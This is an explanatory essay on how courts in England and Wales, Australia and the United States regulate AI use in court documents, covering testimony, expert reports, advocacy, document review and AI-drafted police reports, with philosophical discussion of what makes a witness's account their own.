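# Which Outputs Must Remain a Person's Own and Which May Be Processed by AI

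## How court rules on AI treat testimony, expert opinion, advocacy and document review

Lawyers, witnesses and litigants now use generative AI to prepare papers for court, and courts in several countries have issued rules on the practice. Many of these rules vary with the type of document. Typically, witnesses must keep AI out of their accounts of what they saw, experts may use AI in preparing their opinions but must explain how they used it, and lawyers face few or no special rules when they write arguments or search a client's files.

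The split reflects the more general question of which outputs must remain a person's own and which may go through AI processing. AI processing here means any use of AI on a text or its sources, from transcription and translation to rephrasing, summarising and drafting. Scientists, journalists and governments that consult the public face the same question. Courts are a convenient place to start because they have had to write down their answers document by document.

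### The documents in a civil lawsuit

Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof. The homeowner's solicitor drafts a statement of case, or pleading, which sets out what the builder agreed to do, what went wrong and what the homeowner wants. The builder replies with a defence, and the court learns from the two documents what the parties disagree about. A lawyer usually signs each document, and in England it also carries a statement of truth, a formal assertion that the facts in it are true.

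Each side then searches its own emails, invoices and other records, and gives the other a list of the relevant ones. This search is called document review, and English courts call the wider process disclosure. Each side is responsible for the search of its own records. The list doesn't prove anything about the roof, but the other side can use it to look for proof.

The homeowner may remember what the builder promised, and a neighbour may have watched the tiles go on. Each is a witness of fact, a person who tells a court what they know, including what they saw, heard or did. A solicitor normally prepares the witness statement, and the witness signs it with a statement of truth. The court uses the statement as evidence of what happened, and the other side's lawyer can cross-examine the witness on it at trial.

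Courts let expert witnesses give opinions because of their specialist knowledge, so a surveyor who was never on the site can still give an opinion on why the roof leaks. The expert writes and signs the report, which includes a statement of truth in a form specific to expert reports, and owes a duty to the court that overrides any loyalty to the paying client.

Shortly before the hearing, the homeowner's barrister files a skeleton argument, which outlines the case and refers to the evidence and to earlier decisions. American lawyers file briefs for the same purpose, and Australian lawyers file written submissions. These are all advocacy documents, in which a lawyer presents a client's case. They carry the lawyer's name but no statement of truth, and the judge reads them as argument, which he or she may accept or reject.

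### The Civil Justice Council's proposals for England and Wales

England's Civil Justice Council has considered these papers one at a time. The Council can recommend rules but not make them. It advises the Lord Chancellor, the judiciary and the committee that writes the civil procedure rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation*. In January 2025 the Council agreed to set up a working group on whether lawyers' use of AI for court documents needs rules, according to its web page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The judge Sir Colin Birss chaired the group, whose remit was later widened to include experts' own use of AI.

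In its interim report of 17 February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, the Civil Justice Council first set aside what it called administrative uses, such as spelling and grammar correction, transcription, accessibility software and formatting. These uses don't change the substance of what a document asserts, argues or concludes. For everything else, the Council asked, in essence, whether AI had generated evidence on which a court would have to rely. If so, someone should make a declaration stating whether or how they used AI.

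Statements of case and skeleton arguments fell outside that test. The group proposed no new rule for either, provided the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Barristers and solicitors already have duties not to mislead the court, and a lawyer who relies on an invented case breaches them. The penalties range from public admonition and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The group also worried that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used AI, because legal software increasingly has it built in, and that a compulsory declaration could cause further questions and delay. Garfield Law, a firm in England, already has an AI platform that produces simple court documents, including particulars of claim (the claimant's opening statement of case). Its regulator requires it to designate solicitors who remain accountable.

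The group also saw no pressing need for a declaration on lists of documents, though its reasons were weaker. English courts have accepted technology-assisted review since *Pyrrho Investments v MWB* in 2016, and the group knew of no dispute over newer AI tools that a court had needed to resolve. It admitted that its evidence of cooperation between parties was anecdotal. It also acknowledged that people may test and validate such a tool at the start and then leave the final search to the software, which is more delegation than it would accept for testimony.

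The group made its strictest proposal for witness statements used at trial. Under English rules, these should already be in the witness's own words where practicable, and the business and property courts have further rules meant to stop lawyers from shaping the account. The *White Book*, a commentary that English practitioners rely on, interprets the rules as generally ruling out generative AI in drafting. The group therefore proposed that the lawyer should declare that AI had not generated the content, and it defined "generating" to include "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". For statements made at earlier stages of a case, it asked only for a named lawyer, as with a skeleton argument.

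The group placed experts somewhere between lawyers and witnesses, because it thought expert evidence "may properly include AI generated material". An expert would have to identify the AI tools used and explain every use that was not administrative. The group cited a 2025 Bond Solon survey in which 20% of the 525 experts who responded had used AI in their expert role, and an American case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally submitted misinformation. It was also concerned about fairness between experts if one used AI without disclosing it.

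Consultation confirmed most of this but left the group undecided about witness statements. In an update that the law firm Reed Smith dates to 30 June 2026 and other coverage to July, the group found a strong consensus that existing professional duties suffice for pleadings and skeleton arguments. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, had told it the same. For witness statements, the trade site Local Government Lawyer reported, the group was still asking whether any form of declaration would help the administration of justice or merely complicate it. *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (Legal Futures, 2026) quotes a passage listing statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination as the alternatives under consideration. The doubt was reasonable, because a witness who signs a false statement already risks punishment and has to face cross-examination.

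By the end of October the group had decided in favour of a declaration. Its final report has 15 recommendations, and the legal press has reported the main ones. Lawyers would have no general duty to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents, or to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. An expert would declare any such use of AI in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that any guidance on AI and lists of documents depends on the conclusions of another working group, which is revising the disclosure rules.

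The witness proposal changed between February and October in ways that affect the reasoning behind it. The interim version required the declaration from the lawyer, but the final version, according to press accounts, requires it from the witness. The test now concerns the result of using AI rather than what it was used for, and the group stressed that it does not object to any particular tool. The proposal also seems to distinguish between statements by who is speaking, no longer by whether they are for trial. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, summarised the outcome as no new rules where a lawyer prepares and signs a witness statement. Legal Futures added the necessary qualification that the lawyer is exempt from the declaration only when not giving evidence as a witness of fact. A solicitor who signs a statement recounting the procedural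 history of a case would therefore be treated as an advocate, while one who signs a statement about a meeting they attended would have to make the declaration like any other witness of fact. The meaning of "influenced" is already in dispute, and lawyers told Law360, for *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, that even routine preparation might fall within it.

The group also rejected requiring parties to ask a court's permission before using AI, as Carolino noted, and it called for urgent work on litigants in person, people who conduct their own cases. Their position shows how much of the scheme depends on who signs a document. If the homeowner cannot afford a barrister and writes the skeleton argument with a chatbot, the document is of the same type and does the same job in court, but the homeowner answers to no professional regulator. The argument for leaving advocacy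 documents alone therefore applies only when a regulated advocate is responsible for them.

All of this remains advice until the Civil Procedure Rule Committee drafts the practice direction that the Council wants. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 a judge already told experts to be open about AI, in line with the Council's recommendation. In Northern Ireland, which has its own courts, the Lady Chief Justice has issued a practice direction on AI for all civil proceedings in the Court of Judicature, the county courts and the magistrates' courts, according to the Irish Legal News report *NI*.

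### Rules in force in Australia, Singapore and the United States

New South Wales has had binding rules since 3 February 2025, and they are stricter than anything the Council proposed. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the Supreme Court's practice note, SC Gen 23, and reproduces it in full. Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit (a sworn written statement), a witness statement or a character reference, or to rephrase a witness's evidence. The document itself must declare that generative AI was not used in these ways. The ban does not cover work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting, and in exceptional cases the court may allow AI for an exhibit that accompanies the statement.

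The Supreme Court requires experts to get permission before using AI for their reports. The application must state the program and its version, the proposed use, the expected benefit and any documents the expert plans to give it. An expert who gets permission must mark the parts of the report that drew on AI and attach a record of prompts and settings, unless the court waives the record. The note's examples are of software that analyses sound or video, queries very large data sets or runs statistics, and none involves writing prose.

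Lawyers have far more freedom to use AI. They may use it for chronologies, for summarising and reviewing documents, and for written submissions. If they use it for submissions, the author must verify in the text that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, and may not rely solely on another AI tool to check. The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) added the word "solely" in one of several clarifications announced days before the note took effect. An author who includes the verification reveals that they used AI, so the duty to verify comes close to a duty to declare its use. The Civil Justice Council thought the New South Wales rules appeared to require a statement about AI in pleadings too, but the verification paragraph covers only submissions, summaries and skeletons of argument.

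New South Wales places one serious restriction on the use of AI in document review, to protect confidentiality. A party may put material obtained from an opponent under compulsion into an AI program only if the material stays in a controlled environment, is used only for that case and is not used to train any model. The restriction does not require a person to read the documents or pick out the relevant ones.

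Other courts in the state have followed, most recently the Local Court of New South Wales, whose *Practice Note* (2025) took effect on 12 January 2026. The rules may still change. Chief Justice Bell (2025) invited submissions on SC Gen 23 in November 2025, and the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance, listed the note as under review in June 2026.

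The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, which Chief Justice Mortimer issued on 16 April 2026, does not ban AI outright from any type of document. For pleadings, submissions and lists of documents, the court expects the responsible person to have confirmed that the party can reasonably hope to prove the facts in a pleading, that legal authorities exist and support the point, and that a list meets the court's rules. It does not routinely ask that person to declare AI use in these documents. Evidence must carry a declaration at the start of the document if AI summarised or analysed information on which a witness relies, if it created images or recordings, or if its use might reasonably affect whether the court admits the evidence or how the court assesses it. The court can also demand a declaration in any other situation, and it expects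 everyone, including litigants without lawyers, to be able to tell it which tool they used, how and for what purpose.

The two Australian approaches differ in focus as well as severity, because the Federal Court is concerned mainly with what influences a witness's recollection and New South Wales mainly with whether AI produced the wording. Suppose the homeowner asks a chatbot to summarise two years of emails with the builder, reads the summary and then writes a statement unaided. In the Federal Court, reliance on that summary calls for a declaration. In New South Wales, the summary would seem to count as preparatory work, and the homeowner could truthfully declare that AI had not generated the content. If the homeowner instead writes the statement from memory and asks the chatbot to rephrase it, New South Wales forbids this, while the Federal Court has no specific prohibition and would ask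 whether the rephrasing might affect the use of the evidence.

Singapore is less strict. According to the Civil Justice Council, its courts permit AI in the preparation of court documents and insist on accuracy. They require no declaration up front, though a court may ask a user to declare compliance with the guidance. Some American courts, by contrast, require disclosure for documents that the English approach would exempt. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a brief prepared with generative AI to carry a notice on its first page, and the presiding judge may ask which parts were prepared with it. In the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga requires anyone who uses AI on a complaint, answer, motion, brief or other filed paper to identify the tool and the portions it was used for, explain how they used it, and certify that every citation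 is accurate.

The table sets these rules beside the English recommendations. Singapore is absent because the Council described its guidance only for court documents in general.

| Document | New South Wales (in force) | Federal Court of Australia (in force) | N.D. Texas and Judge Arteaga (in force) | England and Wales (in force) | England and Wales (recommended, October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
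| Statement of case | No specific rule | No routine declaration; responsible person confirms the basis of facts and claims | Judge Arteaga: declaration and certified citations | No AI rule; professional duties and statement of truth | No declaration |
| Skeleton argument, brief or submissions | AI permitted; author verifies citations in the text | No routine declaration; responsible person confirms authorities and evidence | Declaration in both; Judge Arteaga also wants certified citations | No AI rule; professional duties | No declaration |
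| Witness statement | Ban on AI-generated content, with a declaration of non-use | Declaration if AI analysed the witness's sources or may affect the evidence | Judge Arteaga: declaration if filed | No AI rule; witness's own words where practicable | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the content |
| Expert report | Court permission first, then a detailed declaration | Same declaration as for a witness statement | Judge Arteaga: declaration if filed | No AI rule; expert's statement of truth | Declaration if AI generated or influenced the content |
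| List of documents | AI review permitted, within secrecy limits | No routine declaration; list must meet court rules | Judge Arteaga: declaration if filed | No AI rule; technology-assisted review accepted since 2016 | Left to a separate review of disclosure |

Courts disagree about briefs, but the order of strictness is much the same in Australia and in the English proposals. Testimony faces the strictest controls, either alone or with expert opinion, and the lawyers' own work faces the loosest. Signatures do not explain this order, because the homeowner, the surveyor and the barrister all sign what they file and can all face consequences for a falsehood. Nor does the risk of error, since AI can invent a precedent as readily as it can embellish a witness's memory. Why, then, should a court bar AI from the homeowner's account of the doorstep promise, ask the surveyor to declare its use, and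 ignore it when the barrister argues from their documents?

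## Personal knowledge and what a witness's word adds

The simplest answer is that the homeowner, unlike the AI, was on the doorstep. Lawyers say that the homeowner has personal knowledge, which comes from a person's own perception or experience. In American federal courts, *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a witness testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The threshold is low, because the witness's own testimony can supply that evidence. Experts are exempt, and the commentary on Minnesota's parallel *Rule 602. Lack of Personal Knowledge* calls them the only exception.

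The hearsay rule stops parties from getting around this requirement. Suppose the neighbour never heard the builder's promise but heard the homeowner talk about it. The neighbour could truthfully repeat the homeowner's words in court, and the court might take them as proof of the promise. The hearsay rule generally excludes a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that what it says is true. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) lists the four usual worries about human sources: they may lie, express themselves unclearly, misremember or have misperceived the event. A witness who comes to court takes an oath, which makes lying riskier. The judge or jury can watch the witness answer, and the other side's lawyer can ask how close the witness was standing and what they meant by "watertight". The neighbour, who never heard the promise being made, couldn't answer those questions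 about it.

Roth notes that the rule against hearsay is unpopular, partly because it has many exceptions that rest on tradition rather than evidence. English civil courts no longer exclude hearsay. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, the judge hears it and decides how much weight it deserves. An English witness statement must still distinguish what the witness knows first-hand from what they learned elsewhere, and give the source of the latter.

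### The argument and its premises

The case for keeping AI out of a witness's account can be set out in four steps:

1. The court wants to know what this witness perceived.
2. Only the witness has that knowledge.
3. A model can add only inference or invention.
4. So whatever the model adds is not the witness's testimony.

The claim about what the court wants is too narrow, because a judge wants to find out what happened and will look at emails and photographs as well. Witnesses also often draw inferences, such as that a driver was going too fast. But the judge needs to know what each witness adds independently of the other evidence. If the homeowner's statement includes details from the emails without attribution, the judge may count the emails twice, once as emails and once as a memory that appears to confirm them.

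The premise that only the witness has the knowledge holds for what the witness perceived, but it often fails for the event itself. It is true of an unrecorded conversation, but a doorbell camera might have captured the builder's promise word for word. The camera might also show things the homeowner missed, though it would not show what the homeowner noticed or understood.

The claim about inference and invention is true if the model has only the witness's account. If the homeowner types that the builder promised a watertight roof, and the model writes that the builder promised in March that the roof would stay watertight for ten years, the month and the ten years are guesses, even if correct. But a model that also has the doorbell recording can add facts that are true and well supported. The premise should therefore be only that whatever the model adds does not come from the witness's perception.

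The weaker premise still doesn't establish the conclusion, because the witness might adopt the addition. Adoption means accepting as one's own, usually by signing, a text that someone or something else drafted. Witnesses do this whenever they sign a statement that a solicitor has prepared. If a signature can turn the solicitor's sentences into the witness's testimony, it is not obvious why it can't do the same for the model's. (The argument also has little to say about a model that adds nothing and merely rephrases, which raises separate questions about wording and memory.)

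### What a speaker contributes

Whether adoption works depends on what testimony is, and philosophers disagree about that. They use the word more broadly than lawyers do, for anything people tell one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the transmission view, on which a listener can gain knowledge from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge. The view's supporters compare testimony to memory, because people can't know something by remembering it unless they knew it before.

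If the transmission view is right, a homeowner who has no idea whether the builder's promise covered ten years can't turn a statement that it did into testimony by signing it. But this standard is lower than a court's. The neighbour who heard about the promise from an honest homeowner may well know that the builder made it, and could pass that knowledge on. Rule 602 would still bar the neighbour from testifying to it, because the rule requires first-hand knowledge.

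The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects the transmission view. In her best-known example, a teacher believes the biblical story of creation but, out of professional duty, teaches the class that humans evolved from earlier species. The pupils seem to learn this from the teacher, who does not believe it and so does not know it. Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's statements, not the speaker's beliefs, so what matters is whether those statements are reliable. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* calls this the statement view.

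This seems to favour AI drafting, because it suggests that a court could rely on a reliable text whether or not the person who signed it believes it. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's *Learning from Words*, gives some reasons for caution. Lackey herself admits that speakers who pass on knowledge they lack will probably have to meet other, often stricter, psychological conditions. Zimmerman adds that some pupils might change their minds if they learned why their teacher rejected evolution, which suggests that they had been relying on an assumption about the teacher's beliefs. A court also faces a practical difficulty. Anyone can check the textbooks and research behind the teacher's lesson, but an account of an unrecorded promise may rest only on the homeowner's perception and memory. The judge then can't assess the statement's reliability without asking about the homeowner.

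Richard Moran's account gives the signature a more important role. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Peter Graham illustrates the difference in his review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If you watch a friend walk to the fridge for a beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it. A friend who tells you so also gives you a right to complain if there isn't. Oaths, statements of truth and penalties for false evidence look like formal versions of the same arrangement.

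Lackey objects to views of this kind that someone who overhears the friend has received no assurance, yet seems to have just as good a reason to believe there is beer. Graham explains that Moran can accept this. Drivers who cannot enforce a speed limit can still expect others to obey it, because they know the police can enforce it. Similarly, an eavesdropper can rely on the speaker's wish to avoid a justified complaint. This reply is good, but it makes assurance look much more like ordinary evidence that the speaker has been careful. Graham also doubts that all telling is assuring, since small children tell people things without taking on any such responsibility.

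A court needs more than assurance, because the homeowner could accept full responsibility for a statement about a meeting they never attended. Moran's partial answer is that sincere speakers must have the justification they present themselves as having. A witness who says "I saw" offers perception as the justification. This suggests that a witness statement needs both personal knowledge and someone to answer for it, and that a witness can adopt only the parts of a draft they can confirm from memory. A solicitor's draft can meet these requirements and, as far as this argument goes, so can a model's.

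### Whether a machine can testify

The model might be able to vouch for an addition that the witness can't. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) reviews the arguments, including Sanford Goldberg's influential case against. Goldberg argues that your reliance on a thermometer is only as good as your own grounds for trusting it, such as its track record or its manufacturer's reputation, but when you rely on a speaker, whether your belief is justified depends partly on how well the speaker formed theirs.

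The people who make a thermometer are answerable for it in general, but they don't vouch for the reading that one particular child has a temperature of 38.2°C. Freiman and Miller respond that human testimony can be like this too. They imagine a police constable who asks after his wife through a chain of messengers, the last of whom, a paperboy, reports back that she is fine. The paperboy vouches only for having relayed the message accurately. This is a fair point about ordinary conversation, but it doesn't support treating a machine as a witness in court, because the hearsay rule excludes reports like the paperboy's and a court would want to hear from the wife herself.

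Freiman and Miller used the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that is designed to resemble testimony and is subject to similar standards, such as a computer's announcement of a departure gate. They added "quasi" because machines were not playful, stuck to scripts and narrow contexts, made different kinds of mistakes from people, and lacked moral worth. The paper tied these differences to the technology of the time, and at least the first two no longer hold for language models, which can joke and change the subject.

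Fluency does not make a chatbot answerable for what it produces. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that asserting something means doing something others can hold you responsible for. On this view, a machine can't assert anything because nobody can hold it responsible, and its output gives people a reason to believe something only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. This position is contested. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) takes the case for chatbot assertion seriously but concedes that the objections carry weight. Sparrow and Flenady also worry about the opposite error, where people have to answer for claims they never asserted. A homeowner who signs a long AI-drafted statement without noticing the ten years in it would be in that position.

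Roth's approach avoids most of this dispute. She asks whether a court could be misled if it treated a machine's output as a mere object, like a knife. In her opening example, American officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and he said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker north of the border. The appeal court said the marker would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed it by hand, but was not hearsay because a machine had placed it. Roth thinks the marker was still a claim that the court should have been able to test. A machine can be designed to give false results, express its results unclearly or analyse an event wrongly, and these faults are hard to detect when nobody can see how it works.

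Roth does not consider the programmer the real witness either, since designing a machine to report events is not the same as witnessing them. Juries may still sometimes need the programmer's testimony to judge how far to trust the machine. In a case about a machine that tests blood for drugs, another appeal court noted that the technicians could only refer to its printed data. Roth recommends testing the machine in advance, letting the other side try different inputs, and allowing lawyers to challenge its record at trial. She warns that a human expert who merely repeats a machine's result can create "a veneer of scrutiny" while the real source goes unexamined. A witness who signs a model's additions could create the same problem.

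Her checks suit a breath-testing machine, which takes a measurement that others can compare with known samples. They are less useful for a chatbot that was given only the homeowner's account. It measured nothing on the doorstep, so even a complete record of how it works would not show what the builder promised.

### A true account of a forgotten event

Suppose the neighbour watched the roofers two years ago but no longer remembers any of it. A model drafts a statement that says, "I saw the roofers lay the tiles without a waterproof membrane." The statement is true, and the neighbour signs it. Should the court object to the statement?

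It should if the model merely guessed from the fact that missing membranes often cause leaks. The sentence is then true by luck, and even on Lackey's view, nobody can learn from it that the membrane was missing.

In the harder version, the model worked from the neighbour's security camera footage, which shows the whole job clearly, so the text is now reliable. After reading it, the neighbour may even know again that there was no membrane, and can accept responsibility for saying so. By all three philosophical accounts, the judge might learn something true from the statement.

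Yet the statement is misleading, because a court will take "I saw" to mean that the neighbour is speaking from memory. If the builder's lawyer asks whether the roofers might have laid the membrane the day before, the neighbour can only reread the statement. The judge would also think that there was a camera and an independent witness, when there is only a camera. The honest course is to produce the recording and let the neighbour say that they no longer remember.

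Under Rule 803(5) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may read out a record of something the witness once knew but can no longer recall well enough, if the witness made or adopted the record while the memory was fresh and it accurately reflects what the witness knew. The neighbour adopted the text two years too late. If the neighbour had read and corrected a model's draft on the evening of the roofing work, the case for admitting it would be much stronger, even if the model had chosen every word. This suggests that the witness need not have written the text from memory, as long as they could check it against their memory.

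### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A police officer who uses AI to write a report is in much the same position as the neighbour on that evening. The officer was there, still remembers the incident and has an AI-written draft to check. According to RTI's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the body-camera company Axon launched Draft One in spring 2024. It uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a narrative, which the officer is supposed to review, correct and sign. Because Draft One works from audio, the officer has to add anything they saw but nobody mentioned.

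The Associated Press (2024) reported on an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, who had spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with a police dog. Writing the report would normally have taken him another 30 to 45 minutes, but this time the software wrote the first draft. The draft included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which Gilmore did not remember hearing. The software had taken this detail from the recording, but Gilmore could not confirm it from memory. The report could accurately attribute the detail to the recording, but presenting it as his recollection would repeat the fault in the neighbour's statement.

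The origin of such details can matter a great deal, because a police report is often the only official record of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that reports affect decisions about charges, detention before trial and plea bargains. If the defendant pleads guilty, the officer may never be cross-examined. Ferguson fears that "generative suspicion" will replace the detailed human narratives that courts have relied on to decide whether the police had grounds to act. This fear seems especially well founded when a report explains why an officer carried out a search. Whether the officer had good grounds depends on what the police knew at the time, and a model that processes the recording afterwards may produce a better reason than the officer had.

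Some prosecutors object too. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a briefing for a network of reform-minded prosecutors, warns that the tools are prone to error and may weaken accountability. An officer who has to explain a false sentence in court could blame the software. The briefing includes a case study of the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which told local police in 2024 that it would not accept reports written with AI.

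California chose to regulate AI-drafted police reports through the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), which the state's public defenders sponsored and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its supporters complained that police agencies were testing Draft One largely in secret, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The law covers software that drafts a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, as Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524* explains. Every page must name the program and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," according to LCW's *SB 524* (2025). The officer must sign to verify the contents. Vince's *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines* (2025) reported that agencies must also keep the AI's draft and a trail linking the report to the original footage or audio.

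The requirement to keep drafts addresses a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The EFF investigated Draft One and concluded, in an article that Techdirt republished, that the software seemed designed to avoid audits. With the draft, a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed and compare both versions with the recording. SB 524 also provides that a draft is not the officer's official statement, which fits the view that a text becomes testimony only when a person takes responsibility for it. But a signature does not show whether the officer remembered each fact, found it in the footage or simply trusted the software.

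Police departments mainly want the software to save time, and the best evidence suggests that it may not. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers at a medium-sized department, found that Draft One did not make report writing faster. Departments' own figures are much more favourable. KQED reported that Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with the software and 23 without it, a saving of about 65%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reported that Axon's advertising quoted the same department as saying the saving was 82%. The trial deserves more weight because random assignment makes it less likely that officers used the software mainly for easy reports.

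The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Axon (2024) published a study in which narratives written with Draft One scored significantly better than officers' own on terminology and coherence. These are measures of perceived quality, and a report can be coherent and use the right terms while attributing a threat to the wrong person. A useful study would compare signed reports with the recordings and count the errors officers missed, as well as the things they saw that were missing from the report.

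Police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after a three-month trial because it did not save significant time. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts used up some of the time saved, EFF reported. Review is also when officers check the text against their memory, so if a department saves time by rushing it, an officer's signature becomes weaker evidence that the report matches what the officer remembers. Officers could write down what they remember before opening the draft, but they would then be doing part of the writing that the software was supposed to spare them.

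## A witness's own words and the kinds of AI processing that change them

An officer who checks an AI draft against memory will catch a wrong fact more easily than a wrong emphasis. The officer will probably notice if the draft puts the suspect in the wrong car, but may well sign a draft that says the suspect "refused" to stop when the officer would have said only that he didn't stop.

A child who saw a car crash may know what happened but lack the words for it. English civil courts want a witness's own wording as well as their personal knowledge, so it isn't enough for the witness to check the facts in an account worded by another person or an AI. The witness's wording matters because it shows how sure they are and how closely they were watching, which a judge needs to know before relying on them. The wording of a question or draft can also change the memory itself, so that the witness honestly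 remembers something that came from it.

### The own-words rule and Practice Direction 57AC

Practice Direction 32, which applies throughout the English civil courts, requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. The Civil Justice Council noted in its interim report that a lawyer can comply by writing down what the witness says. Since 2021, Practice Direction 57AC has set stricter requirements for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, specialist courts that hear commercial and property disputes.

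It regulates how the lawyer obtains the account as well as the finished text. The lawyer should avoid leading questions, which suggest their own answers. "What did the builder tell you about the roof?" is an open question, while "Did the builder guarantee the roof for ten years?" is a leading one. The lawyer keeps a record of the interview and may take primary responsibility for drafting the statement, but all of its content must come from that record. The lawyer then signs a certificate that the statement complies. The witness confirms that the statement is their own account, and states how well they remember the important points and whether documents have refreshed their memory.

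Two judgments from 2013 show the worries behind these rules. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, a dispute about investment advice, Mr Justice Leggatt wrote that people rewrite their memories whenever they recall them, and that litigation makes this worse. Witnesses often have a stake in the result or some loyalty to one side. They may give a statement years after the event, having just read the documents, and then reread the lawyer's draft several times before trial. By then, their memory may be based more on the paperwork than on what they experienced. Leggatt concluded that in a commercial case a judge should rely little, if at all, on witnesses' memories of meetings and conversations, and mainly on the documents and known or probable facts.

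According to Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, the High Court in *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* criticised witness statements that were used for argument and commentary, and struck out the offending parts. A witness who comments on emails they never saw at the time adds nothing to the emails and gives the lawyer an extra chance to argue the case.

A witness's own words are worth protecting even if judges should work from the documents, as Leggatt advised in *Gestmin*. Many disputes have no useful documents, such as the one over the homeowner's doorstep conversation with the builder. The Court of Appeal also held in *Kogan v Martin* in 2019 that *Gestmin* does not entitle judges to disregard recollection. I take Leggatt's warning as a reason to protect memory earlier, since a rule about the wording of the final statement cannot help a witness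 whose memory has already changed.

### One sentence through six kinds of processing

Suppose the homeowner's neighbour tells the solicitor, "I seen them putting the tiles on, I think it was the Tuesday, and I don't remember seeing no black sheet stuff under them." The table shows what different kinds of AI processing might do to this sentence. These are invented examples of what can go wrong, and a good tool will often do better.

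| Processing | What the sentence might become |
|---|---|
| Transcription | "I seen them putting the tiles on, I think it was the Thursday, and I don't remember seeing no black sheet stuff under them." |
| Grammar correction | "I saw them putting the tiles on. I think it was the Tuesday, and I don't remember seeing any black sheet stuff under them." |
| Translation, if the neighbour had spoken Turkish | "They put the tiles on, I think on the Tuesday, and I don't remember any black sheet under them." |
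| Rephrasing | "I watched the roofers install the tiles on Tuesday and did not see a waterproof membrane." |
| Summary | "The neighbour confirms that the roofers fitted no membrane." |
| Drafting | "On Tuesday 12 March I had a clear view from my garden as the roofers fixed the tiles directly to the battens, with no membrane beneath." |

Transcription is meant to leave a witness's words unchanged, so any change is an error, and some errors are serious. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper and found that about 1% of its transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Newer systems may well do better. Software can also mistake background speech for part of the conversation. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a police report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had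 turned into a frog, because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. Any reader would notice that error, but only the witness is likely to notice if a transcript gives the wrong day. The Civil Justice Council treated transcription as an administrative use, but also noted that no general rule requires lawyers to check automatic transcripts.

Grammar correction did little harm here, though it still involves some interpretation. "I seen them" could mean that the neighbour saw the roofers once or had seen them several times. A program that took the double negative literally would reverse the neighbour's meaning.

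Translation can lose information that English has no compact way to express. Turkish verbs have one past-tense ending that usually signals that the speaker witnessed the event and another that signals hearsay or inference. "They put the tiles on" could translate either, so an English judge could not tell from that translation whether a Turkish-speaking neighbour had indicated that they saw the work or that they worked out later what had happened. A good translator would add "I saw" or "apparently".

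Rephrasing made the sentence more professional and changed the evidence in four places. The neighbour's doubt about the day disappeared. "Seen" became "watched", which suggests sustained attention. "Black sheet stuff" became "a waterproof membrane", which the neighbour didn't call it and may not be qualified to identify. Most importantly, "I don't remember seeing" became "did not see". The summary then treated the neighbour's failure to see a membrane as proof that there was none. The draft added a date, a viewpoint and a technical detail about battens that the neighbour hadn't mentioned and that the builder's lawyer could ask about.

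Even a small edit can be important. SmarterArticles gives the example of a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband in one version and "into" it in another. The second version could help justify a shooting.

### Experiments on AI editing

There is some evidence that models make changes of this kind. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people had written in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The revisions significantly changed the meaning, even when the researchers asked only for grammar edits. This is a problem for any rule that exempts all grammar correction, because a general-purpose chatbot asked to fix the grammar may change more than the grammar. A conventional spelling and grammar checker carries less risk because it proposes one change at a time.

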